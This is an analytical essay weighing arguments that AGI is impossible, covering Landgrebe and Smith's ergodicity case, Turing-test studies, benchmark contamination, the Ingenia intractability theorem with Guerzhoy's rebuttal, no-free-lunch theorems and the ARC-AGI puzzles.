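A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Someone who rolls a fair die a thousand times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a thousand people who roll a die once each. In symbols, if X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t and E[X] is its average over all possible histories, then for an ergodic process

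(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that a system's average over time equals its average over all possible histories if the system does not divide into separate regions that its histories never leave. If it does divide, the two averages can differ. Suppose a bag holds one die with a 1 on every face and another with a 6 on every face, and each player draws a die and keeps it. The average over all possible players is 3.5, but each player's own average is either 1 or 6, and players cannot learn about the other die from their own rolls.

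Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from Ole Peters, who has written about ergodicity in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the gamble seems to pay 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5 per cent per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

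Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, which is 5 per cent growth a round, yet three of the four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the average over all possible players is about £13,000, but the typical player has about 52 pence and only about one player in seven is ahead. A few extremely lucky players keep the average high, while in the long run almost everyone's wealth shrinks towards zero.

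The example is a good warning against confusing the two averages, but it does not show that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. The gamble's rule can be stated in a sentence and simulated perfectly by a short program. Someone who watched a single player for long enough could work out the rule, because the sequence of wins and losses is ergodic even though the player's wealth is not. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. Their claim that modelling such systems is impossible therefore depends on this lack of patterns, and the gamble is not evidence for it. Human behaviour does seem to contain many patterns, such as grammar, office hours and what people say at funerals.

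### From the gamble to training data

Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning through the difference between the errors a system makes in training and those it will make later. Let f be the trained system, xᵢ an example, yᵢ the right answer and ℓ a measure of how wrong the system's answer is. Training makes the average error on n examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Users care about the true risk, R(f), the expected error on the cases they will bring. The training error is a good estimate of the true risk if those cases come from the training distribution, the statistical source of the training examples. A spam filter trained on emails from 2015 may do badly on a type of fraud invented later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings always produce such novelties, so the cases a system meets in use will never all come from its training distribution.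 A low training error therefore does not guarantee a low true risk.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can do well without one. The old fraud filter might still catch the new fraud if the message asks for a bank password in the usual way. To prove that success is impossible, they would need to show that the novelties of human life regularly defeat anything a program could learn from the past. Their inequality does not measure how much the two distributions differ, which could be a little or a lot.

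### Two replies from theory

Some defenders of AGI appeal to universal approximation, a result about neural networks that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved around 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε. There is a network g with one hidden layer that stays within the margin over the whole range:

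|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x, where g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b).

Here A, b and C contain the weights, and σ, which must not be a polynomial, is a fixed function applied to each number in turn. Roughly speaking, each hidden unit contributes a simple shape, and enough of these can together approximate any curve. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network can approximate it as closely as desired.

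Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. This is correct, so the theorem alone does not establish that AGI can be built. They also object, less convincingly, that the theorem covers fixed functions on bounded ranges, whereas life is open-ended and may contain no stable function to learn. Whether to take an umbrella changes daily, but the way the decision depends on the forecast hardly changes. If the input includes enough of the circumstances, the function might be fairly stable even as they change.

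The other reply comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. This proposal, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, goes further than the Church–Turing thesis, which is only about calculation. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot meet his strict standard for quantum systems, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that could. The case for AGI then has three steps.

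1. The brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. Physical laws determine how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system at time t is e^(−iHt/ħ) applied to its starting state, where ħ is a constant and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy.
3. A universal quantum computer could therefore simulate the brain to any accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture and doubt that modern physics supports it. Even if it is true, a programmer would need the Hamiltonian and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements. This seems a very good reason not to expect AGI from a particle-by-particle copy of a brain.

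Landgrebe and Smith's claim is more limited than it first sounds. They write that their view is compatible with simulating a brain in principle, because they deny only that anyone will obtain the necessary model in practice. Penrose's objection, by contrast, would hold even if a programmer had perfect information about the brain.

They also reply that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single history and would not predict an open environment. But the same is true of a person. If a computer reproduced a good lawyer's thinking and could exchange messages with clients, it would give them good legal advice without having to foresee what they would ask next.

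### Does AGI need a perfect model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, reviewed the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He questions the book's premise that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software. He distinguishes emulation, in which a machine goes through the same steps as the original, from simulation, in which it only has to produce the same results. For example, merge sort simulates bubble sort without emulating it. He thinks most AI researchers would be content with simulation, and that they do not need to match any particular person, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall within it. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still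 do not understand feathers.

Landgrebe and Smith also set a very high standard for the model. They argue that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people at complex tasks in natural environments, and that a self-driving car needs the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not that reliable. A self-driving car might cause accidents of a kind that people never cause and still be safer, if it has fewer serious accidents overall. Landgrebe and Smith give other examples of failure, such as a machine that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question or misses a pun, but people sometimes do these things too.

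Rapaport goes further and argues that imperfect models may be better. A model is useful because it leaves things out, and an agent that ignored nothing would have too much to consider before it could act. A hot-air balloonist, for example, does not want to know the position of every atom of gas in the balloon. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith reject approximations of complex systems because, they write, the results "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a problem for long-range forecasts. Errors in a weather forecast also grow quickly, but forecasters take new measurements every day and start again. Similarly, a driver corrects course many times a minute and so does not need to predict the whole journey accurately.

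Much of Rapaport's review concerns the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith cite Turing's proof about whether computations stop as an example of the mathematical impossibility they mean, but they offer no comparable proof about complex systems. Rapaport finds that they repeatedly write of "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model, which supports only the claim that nobody can model such systems yet. They also say that the necessary advance will never come, since it would be even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which Rapaport regards as an appeal to authority. He adds that a textbook on complex systems on which Landgrebe and Smith rely describes such systems as algorithmic.

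The long failure to find exact models of turbulence or the brain is not proof, but it is some evidence that such models will be hard to find. Engineers, however, built steam engines and aircraft without exact models of the fluids involved. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith extend the argument to all of inanimate nature, which they say also behaves in ways that mathematical models cannot capture. If engineers can build an aircraft that flies through turbulence without a model that captures turbulence in this sense, they may also be able to build AGI without a model that captures the brain.

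Rapaport does not claim to show that AGI will arrive. In 2024 he thought that language models only appeared to understand, and he expected AGI to need both statistical learning and other methods, such as explicitly programming common sense.

### How do brains cope?

People manage fairly well in a world that Landgrebe and Smith consider non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But a brain is also a finite physical system with only the past to learn from. It is hard to see why the past would be a good enough guide for a brain but not for a neural network. If the world contains enough regularity for brains to learn from, a program can presumably learn from some of it too.

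"Without any preparation" also seems wrong. A child needs years of experience to hold an adult conversation, and the child's brain is itself the result of a very long evolution. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) relied on both facts in their early paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, which explained that people interpret one another by drawing on their life experience and on abilities that evolved because they helped our ancestors survive.

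In that paper, Landgrebe and Smith gave a different reason why people can cope. A machine has to predict a suitable next remark, whereas people have intentions and decide what to say. Someone who does not understand a foreigner can switch to gestures or give up. This may well be an important difference between people and language models, but it has little to do with ergodicity. A program with a goal can also switch to another method when the first one fails, so they would have to show that such goals cannot serve the same function as human intentions.

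Evolution poses a further difficulty for their argument. In 2019 they accepted that something without human DNA or neurons could evolve to hold convincing conversations, if it had real intentions, the ability to modify itself as our ancestors' genes did over some three million years, and enough environmental pressure. Evolution produced human conversation without a mathematical model of it, so a process can produce a good talker even if nobody understands how conversation works. Training a neural network is similar in this respect, since engineers choose a procedure and a measure of success, and the resulting network may do things they could not have specified.

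Landgrebe and Smith would reply that the finished network is still a mathematical model, and that a model produced by optimisation will be no more adequate than one written by people. But if "adequate" means able to do what people do, they are assuming what they set out to prove. Finding out whether trained networks can do what people do requires testing them.

### Conversation as a test case

In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that a machine must be able to converse as people do to count as AGI, and that no program could do so "for mathematical reasons". Later events can test this second claim. They named three obstacles they considered insurmountable: no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, no collection of training data could cover its variety, and much of what people mean is implicit and so missing from any record of their words.

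Landgrebe and Smith attributed the first obstacle mainly to dialogue's lack of the Markov property. A process has this property if its next state depends only on its present state, as in a board game where the current square and the roll of the dice determine the next position. In their example of a conversation, Mary says something in the seventh round that refers back to the third and reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about. His answer makes sense to him but surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that nobody could formalise the relation between one remark and the next.

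They then described the limits of the available methods. Differential equations can handle only a few variables. The models that economists use for share prices assume that each change is independent of the past. Neural networks need data with repeated patterns, and reinforcement learning needs an automatic score, which conversation doesn't provide. The chatbots of the time seemed to confirm this pessimism. They gave bland replies such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as a conversation went on. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in one test.

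Later language models avoided several of these obstacles. They take in the whole conversation so far, up to a large limit, so a remark in round seven can depend on one in round three. They only have to answer sensibly once Jack has mentioned a memory, without foreseeing what he will remember. Developers also found a way to score conversations by asking people to rate the replies and training another model to predict their ratings.

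*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested how convincing the results were. In the study, 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, played 1,023 games. The games used Turing's set-up, and the interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with both hidden players at once. The machine was GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, or Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist.

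When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators took it for the human in 73 per cent of games, significantly more often than they chose the real person. LLaMa with the same instructions was chosen in 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance. Eliza was chosen in 23 per cent and GPT-4o, which had no character to play, in 21 per cent.

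Five minutes is a short time for two conversations. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran a version without a time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Their 2026 revision also describes a replication in which Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes. The replication had 205 participants and 396 games, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators correctly identified the machine. A lower figure means a more convincing machine, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

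| Test | Time limit | System | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, Prolific workers | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, playing a character | 24% |
| Jones and Bergen, undergraduates | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, playing a character | 31% |
| Replication by Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | GPT-5, playing a character | 41% |
| Replication by Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 44% |
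| Temtsin and colleagues | None | GPT-4-Turbo | 97% |

In the test without a time limit, 36 of 37 interrogators recognised the machine, after about 14 minutes on average. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature. However, they used GPT-4-Turbo, which was already old when the 15-minute replication tested GPT-5, and told it to write formally and in no more than two sentences. Either the older model or these instructions could explain much of the difference between the two tests' results. They found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, so the lack of a time limit may not be why interrogators recognised the machine.

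They also ran the game that Turing used as his standard of comparison, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43 per cent. GPT-5 and LLaMa did about as well as these men in the 15-minute replication, although the comparison is rough because the conditions differed.

Another criticism is that the interrogators were poor judges. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), several earlier studies, including one by Jones and Bergen, showed only that AI can pass a very simple version of the test in which people do badly. A perfect imitation of a person should win only half the time, so a machine that wins 73 per cent of the time has probably learned what interrogators expect a person to sound like. This is impressive, but it is not the same as talking exactly as people do.

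Landgrebe and Smith can say without contradicting themselves that none of this meets their conditions. They wrote in 2019 that Turing's original test was not a useful criterion for AGI, and they proposed a harder one. In their test, the conversation can be any length, the machine must do more than react to the other person, the two must speak aloud, and the machine must see the person's face and gestures. Typed conversations of 5 or 15 minutes do not test most of these requirements.

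The results are much harder to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's reasons. If human conversation were too varied for any training data to cover, the machines should have failed within five minutes, since the interrogators could ask about anything. Landgrebe and Smith expected them to, writing that machines struggle even to open a conversation and that most people would rapidly notice something abnormal. They may still be right that no machine will satisfy their harder criterion, but they need a new argument for it, because the old one also ruled out what GPT-4.5 did.

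### What the benchmarks can show

Defenders of AGI also point to rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 software problems that programmers reported on the website GitHub. A system has to fix the software, and automatic tests check the result. Developers later began using SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of problems that people had checked by hand, on which the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent.

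In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. This is a sign of contamination, in which a benchmark's problems or answers get into the training data, so that a system can recall what it was supposed to work out.

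Contamination raises a system's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct repairs, which lowers it. For the audit, OpenAI's staff chose problems that a model had often failed, so the 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't measure how far they overstate what the systems can do.

Landgrebe and Smith compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which uses private commercial code to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith note that the SWE-bench Pro tasks were also deliberately longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the gap.

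OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Even if the best system passed every broken task, it still solved about 50 of every 70 sound ones, whereas the best system eight months earlier solved at most 23 of every 70. The improvement was therefore large, unless many sound tasks had also leaked into the training data.

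Other benchmarks have similar problems. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination that was reliable in all circumstances. They also report that some companies privately tested many versions of their models on a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models, then published only the best result. They see these as cases of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

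Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that any of this proves their thesis. A bad test cannot establish whether a system has an ability, and they accept that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination. They also describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

They predict that tests with continually renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long conversation contains sentences that nobody has written before. They probably mean that machines will fail when the underlying pattern is new. The ARC-AGI puzzles and unsolved problems in mathematics are better tests of that than repairs that programmers made years ago.

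## Can human-level cognition be learned from examples in feasible time?

Rapaport complained that Landgrebe and Smith called AGI mathematically impossible without offering a proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues offer a proof of a somewhat different claim. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, which leaves open the possibility of a humanlike program, but they say that finding one by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data, whatever method the engineers used.

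### Fast methods and hard problems

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, n. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for some fixed c. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could only handle problems with n about 10 higher.

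The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where a completed grid is easy to check but a very large one seems to take a lot of trial and error to complete. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. So if P and NP are different, no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

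### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation written as n bits and b is something a person did in that situation, written as m bits. The pairs come from a distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s, which leaves out most of B.

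They call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning. Given a whole number K and a way to draw samples from D, the engineer has to find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for new situations s drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is how often a random choice would look human. If there are 256 possible behaviours and people might show 4 of them, it is 4/256, or about 1.56 per cent. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large. If ε(n) is 1/n² and n is 100, the program passes by looking human 1.57 per cent of the time.

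The engineer also has error-free data, a guarantee that a suitable program exists, and the freedom to use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, so the argument does not depend on the changes between training and use that Landgrebe and Smith emphasise. The finished program may also run quickly, in which case the only difficulty is finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that AI-by-Learning is intractable even with these advantages, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

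### How the proof works

The proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that is already known to be hard. Somebody supplies a size limit k and samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. They also promise that one of two things is true:

- Perfect: some fast program no longer than k predicts y from x correctly every time.
- Chance: no program of that length, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

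The problem is to distinguish the perfect case from the chance case. If n is 10,000 and c is ½, the programs in the chance case beat a coin toss by at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases seem easy to tell apart. His proof uses randomness, so the conclusion that no fast method exists also depends on the common belief that random choices do not make NP problems easy.

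Now suppose that somebody had a fast learning method M for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are only two behaviours, so chance is one half.
2. Run M many times on samples of these pairs.
3. Test each program that M produces on fresh samples, and keep the most accurate one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program is clearly right more than half the time, and "chance" if it is not.

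In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding one that beats chance. If δ(n) is 1/n, for example, the probability that 5n runs all fail is less than 1 per cent. In the chance case no program beats chance, so no run can find one. All four steps take polynomial time, so together they would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If no fast method exists for such problems, M cannot exist.

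### What the authors conclude about AGI

Companies produce AI systems in months or years, so on this view the systems cannot have solved the learning problem. Van Rooij and colleagues call them "decoys". They expect these systems to make errors in exponentially many situations, however impressive they seem, and argue that the systems appear human-like because the tests are lenient. They think any system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

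They also reject building language, reasoning and perception separately. If engineers could quickly learn the parts and quickly combine them, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. If all this is right, training on human behaviour will not produce a general machine with a mind like ours, and most of the popular picture is wrong.

The estimate of a few decades does not follow from the theorem, even if the proof is sound. NP-hardness concerns how fast the required computation grows as situations become more complex. It does not determine how much computation is needed for situations as complex as those people face, and that amount could in principle be feasible.

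Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument when they criticise companies for describing AGI as inevitable. We can know that a search will succeed in practice only if we have a procedure that finds the object in a realistic time. Nobody has shown that they have such a procedure for AGI, but this only makes AGI uncertain.

### Two meanings of D

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof fails because the meaning of D changes. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The proof has to allow this because step 2 runs M on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method could learn very well from human behaviour but be useless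 on those samples, in which case the four steps would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

The proof would work if M had to learn from every distribution of this kind. But Guerzhoy says the problem would then be the general one of learning any fast function from examples, and should not be called AI-by-Learning. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some fast functions cannot be learned in practice. Human behaviour might be one of them, but the proof does not establish that.

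Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio ad absurdum. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image recognition dataset. The same steps would then prove that no program can learn to label those photographs in feasible time, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. One could also substitute the task of telling dark images from bright ones, where dark means an average brightness below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. That task is certainly tractable, because a learner only has to find the threshold.

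The very low pass mark causes a similar problem. Most long strings of bits are gibberish, so a randomly chosen behaviour would almost never look human. A program that always answered "I don't know" would sometimes look human, perhaps in one situation in a hundred, which is far better than chance. So if D were really the distribution of human behaviour, the task as stated would probably be trivial. Van Rooij and colleagues could raise the pass mark, but they would still need to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

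Guerzhoy considers the possible defence that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample from. This restriction excludes very little. It still allows distributions in which people mostly produce ungrammatical nonsense, or in which every behaviour comes from a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can feasibly work out from its output.

The hard cases in Hirahara's paper are unlike human behaviour. In his perfect case, y indicates whether the number of 1s at certain positions in x is odd or even. A rule of this type that fits the samples is easy to find, because each sample gives an equation and the standard method of Gaussian elimination solves the equations together. But it is hard to decide whether a program below the size limit could express the rule.

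An engineer who could exceed the size limit would therefore easily learn to predict y in these cases. Real engineers have limited memory, but they rarely need the shortest program that works. So the cases behind the Ingenia theorem are hard for a reason that seems to have little to do with building AI. Hirahara notes, however, that some fast functions are hard to learn even without a tight size limit, if standard assumptions in cryptography are true.

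### Worst cases and typical cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a whole formula true. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not-a or c) and (not-b or not-c).

Making a and c true and b false satisfies all three brackets. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations. In 1971, Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. Unless P equals NP, no method solves every SAT problem quickly.

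This particular formula is easy, however, because each bracket contains only two terms. That makes it a 2-SAT problem, and 2-SAT problems are always easy. "a or b" means that if either is false, the other must be true. A program can follow chains of these implications from each variable. The formula is unsatisfiable only if, for some variable, assuming it true forces it to be false and assuming it false forces it to be true. Checking for this takes very little time, even with millions of variables.

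Many formulas that are not 2-SAT problems can also be solved in practice. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check, for example, that two circuits always give the same output, and solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. A typical solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of choices that caused it, goes back and never tries that combination again. Real circuits consist of parts that interact in limited ways, so one recorded contradiction can rule out an enormous number of possibilities. Some much smaller formulas still defeat every solver, such as those that encode breaking a good cipher.

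Something similar has happened with other hard problems. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits a proof of P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. So it is possible to do well on the problems people care about without a fast method for the worst cases.

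Whether AGI is feasible by this route depends on whether human behaviour is more like a circuit or a cipher. The circuit seems the better comparison, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players only make moves that the rules allow, for instance, and natural images contain patterns within patterns. People also have to be predictable enough for others to understand them, whereas a cipher's designers try to remove every pattern that an outsider could use. The language models that interrogators mistook for people in five-minute conversations had clearly learned a great deal of this structure, but they may not have learned everything AGI would need.

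### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy thinks a repair is conceivable but describes several barriers, one of which is that "human-like" has no precise definition. To prove that human behaviour is hard to learn, someone would first have to describe its distribution mathematically, or at least show that it is almost arbitrary in some relevant sense, and nobody has come close to doing either.

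A critic might instead argue that some human behaviour is unlearnable, because people can follow algorithms and some algorithms produce output that no learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is so limited. They usually need pen and paper, and learning becomes much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave those steps out, the problem may be unlearnable for people too. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, neither a learner nor another person could predict the encrypted text without the key.

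The algorithms that people do follow are also mostly well known. If the training data contained a program for each of them, a system could probably learn what it needed from those programs. Guerzhoy admits that nobody has written code that behaves like a person in general, or shown that it is possible. To repair the argument, someone would have to identify behaviour that is both unlearnable and important enough that a machine without it would fall short of AGI.

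He says he has not proved the opposite claim, that AGI through machine learning is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless restated the result in a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, in which they warn psychologists not to replace human participants with AI systems. They treat the theorem as established and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, which had been public since 2024. Van Rooij's wording has also become stronger. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes her as saying that AI systems can "never" be trained sufficiently to reach human-level cognition, and that companies will not get close even with astronomical resources. Some of the article's advice does not depend on the theorem. Tide tables predicted the tides long before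 anyone could explain them, and a system that predicts what people do might likewise explain nothing about how they think. This is a good reason for psychologists to be cautious, but a machine could be generally capable without being a good theory of the mind.

### No free lunch

The remaining barrier concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the examples equally well. Critics of AGI sometimes appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, often summarised as the claim that no learning method is better than any other. If that were true of the real world, a machine that learned well across the whole range of human tasks would seem impossible.

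A small case illustrates the theorems. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and a learner has seen the right answers for six. The answers for the other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, all of which fit what the learner has seen. If these four possibilities are equally likely, any guesses about the two strings will get one right on average. A sophisticated method therefore does no better on them than flipping a coin or deliberately predicting the opposite of every apparent pattern. The same holds for longer strings if every possible rule is equally likely.

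That condition makes the theorem true but largely irrelevant to AGI. Almost all possible rules have no pattern. Strings of 10 bits give 1,024 inputs and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one rule in 16 million has a description that short, even though the complete list of a rule's answers takes only 1,024 bits. Nobody could learn the rest except by memorising them. If all rules were equally likely, the past would be no guide to anything, and people could not learn either.

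In a world with patterns, a learner whose biases suit those patterns will do better than others. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, the type that learned to label ImageNet's photographs. It applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so once it learns to recognise an ear in one corner, it can recognise one in the middle. This is very useful with photographs, because objects look much the same wherever they appear, but it wouldn't help with random dots.

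The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem. People are not general in that sense, which is one reason LeCun denies that human intelligence is general at all. But AGI only requires a machine to handle the tasks that people can do, and human brains show that one physical system can have biases that suit a very wide range of them. Guerzhoy allows that engineers may never find equally good biases, and says only that nobody has proved that finding them is mathematically impossible.

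Evolution did produce such biases, and in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy uses this against intractability arguments in general. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, and producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks anyone forced to choose should prefer to doubt that P and NP differ. It is simpler to deny that producing language users is intractable.

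Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that evolution did not learn from a sample of human behaviour, so its success does not contradict a theorem about learning from one. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet. Its success shows that a finite amount of time and resources is enough, but not that a company has that much. However, engineers do not have to start where evolution started, because they can train their systems on what people have already written.

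## Do systems trained on data generalise to what they have not seen?

Training on human writing gives a neural network a better start than evolution had, but AGI would have to handle problems nobody has written about. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks the field has mistaken a large stock of skills for intelligence. LeCun thinks a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong on long tasks. Other critics object that models stop learning once their makers release them. All three objections concern present methods, so experiments can test them.

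### Skills and the ability to acquire them

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that a fair comparison of two systems must account for what each started with, how much practice it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it practised. Suppose Ana and Ben get the same mark in a Spanish exam. If Ana studied for three months and Ben for ten years, Ana is probably better at learning languages, but the exam doesn't measure that.

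Developers can raise a program's skill at almost any single task by giving it more practice. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) estimates that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, played 196 million games. At two hours a game, that is nearly 45,000 years of play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had the equivalent of 200 years of practice and beat top players. But at first it could play only one of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings, and only on maps it knew. Even human beginners can still play after switching race, though perhaps badly.

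If machines can only acquire skills in this way, no single machine will handle the full range of human tasks, because people keep meeting tasks for which nobody has prepared 200 years of practice. However, after initial training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's message, with no change to their weights. Someone can explain the rules of an invented card game and start playing it with the model a minute later. Chollet's own test measures something close to this ability.

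### The ARC-AGI tests

The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every area enclosed by green squares turns yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps very little. The rules rely on simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

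Language models did badly at first. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has since verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

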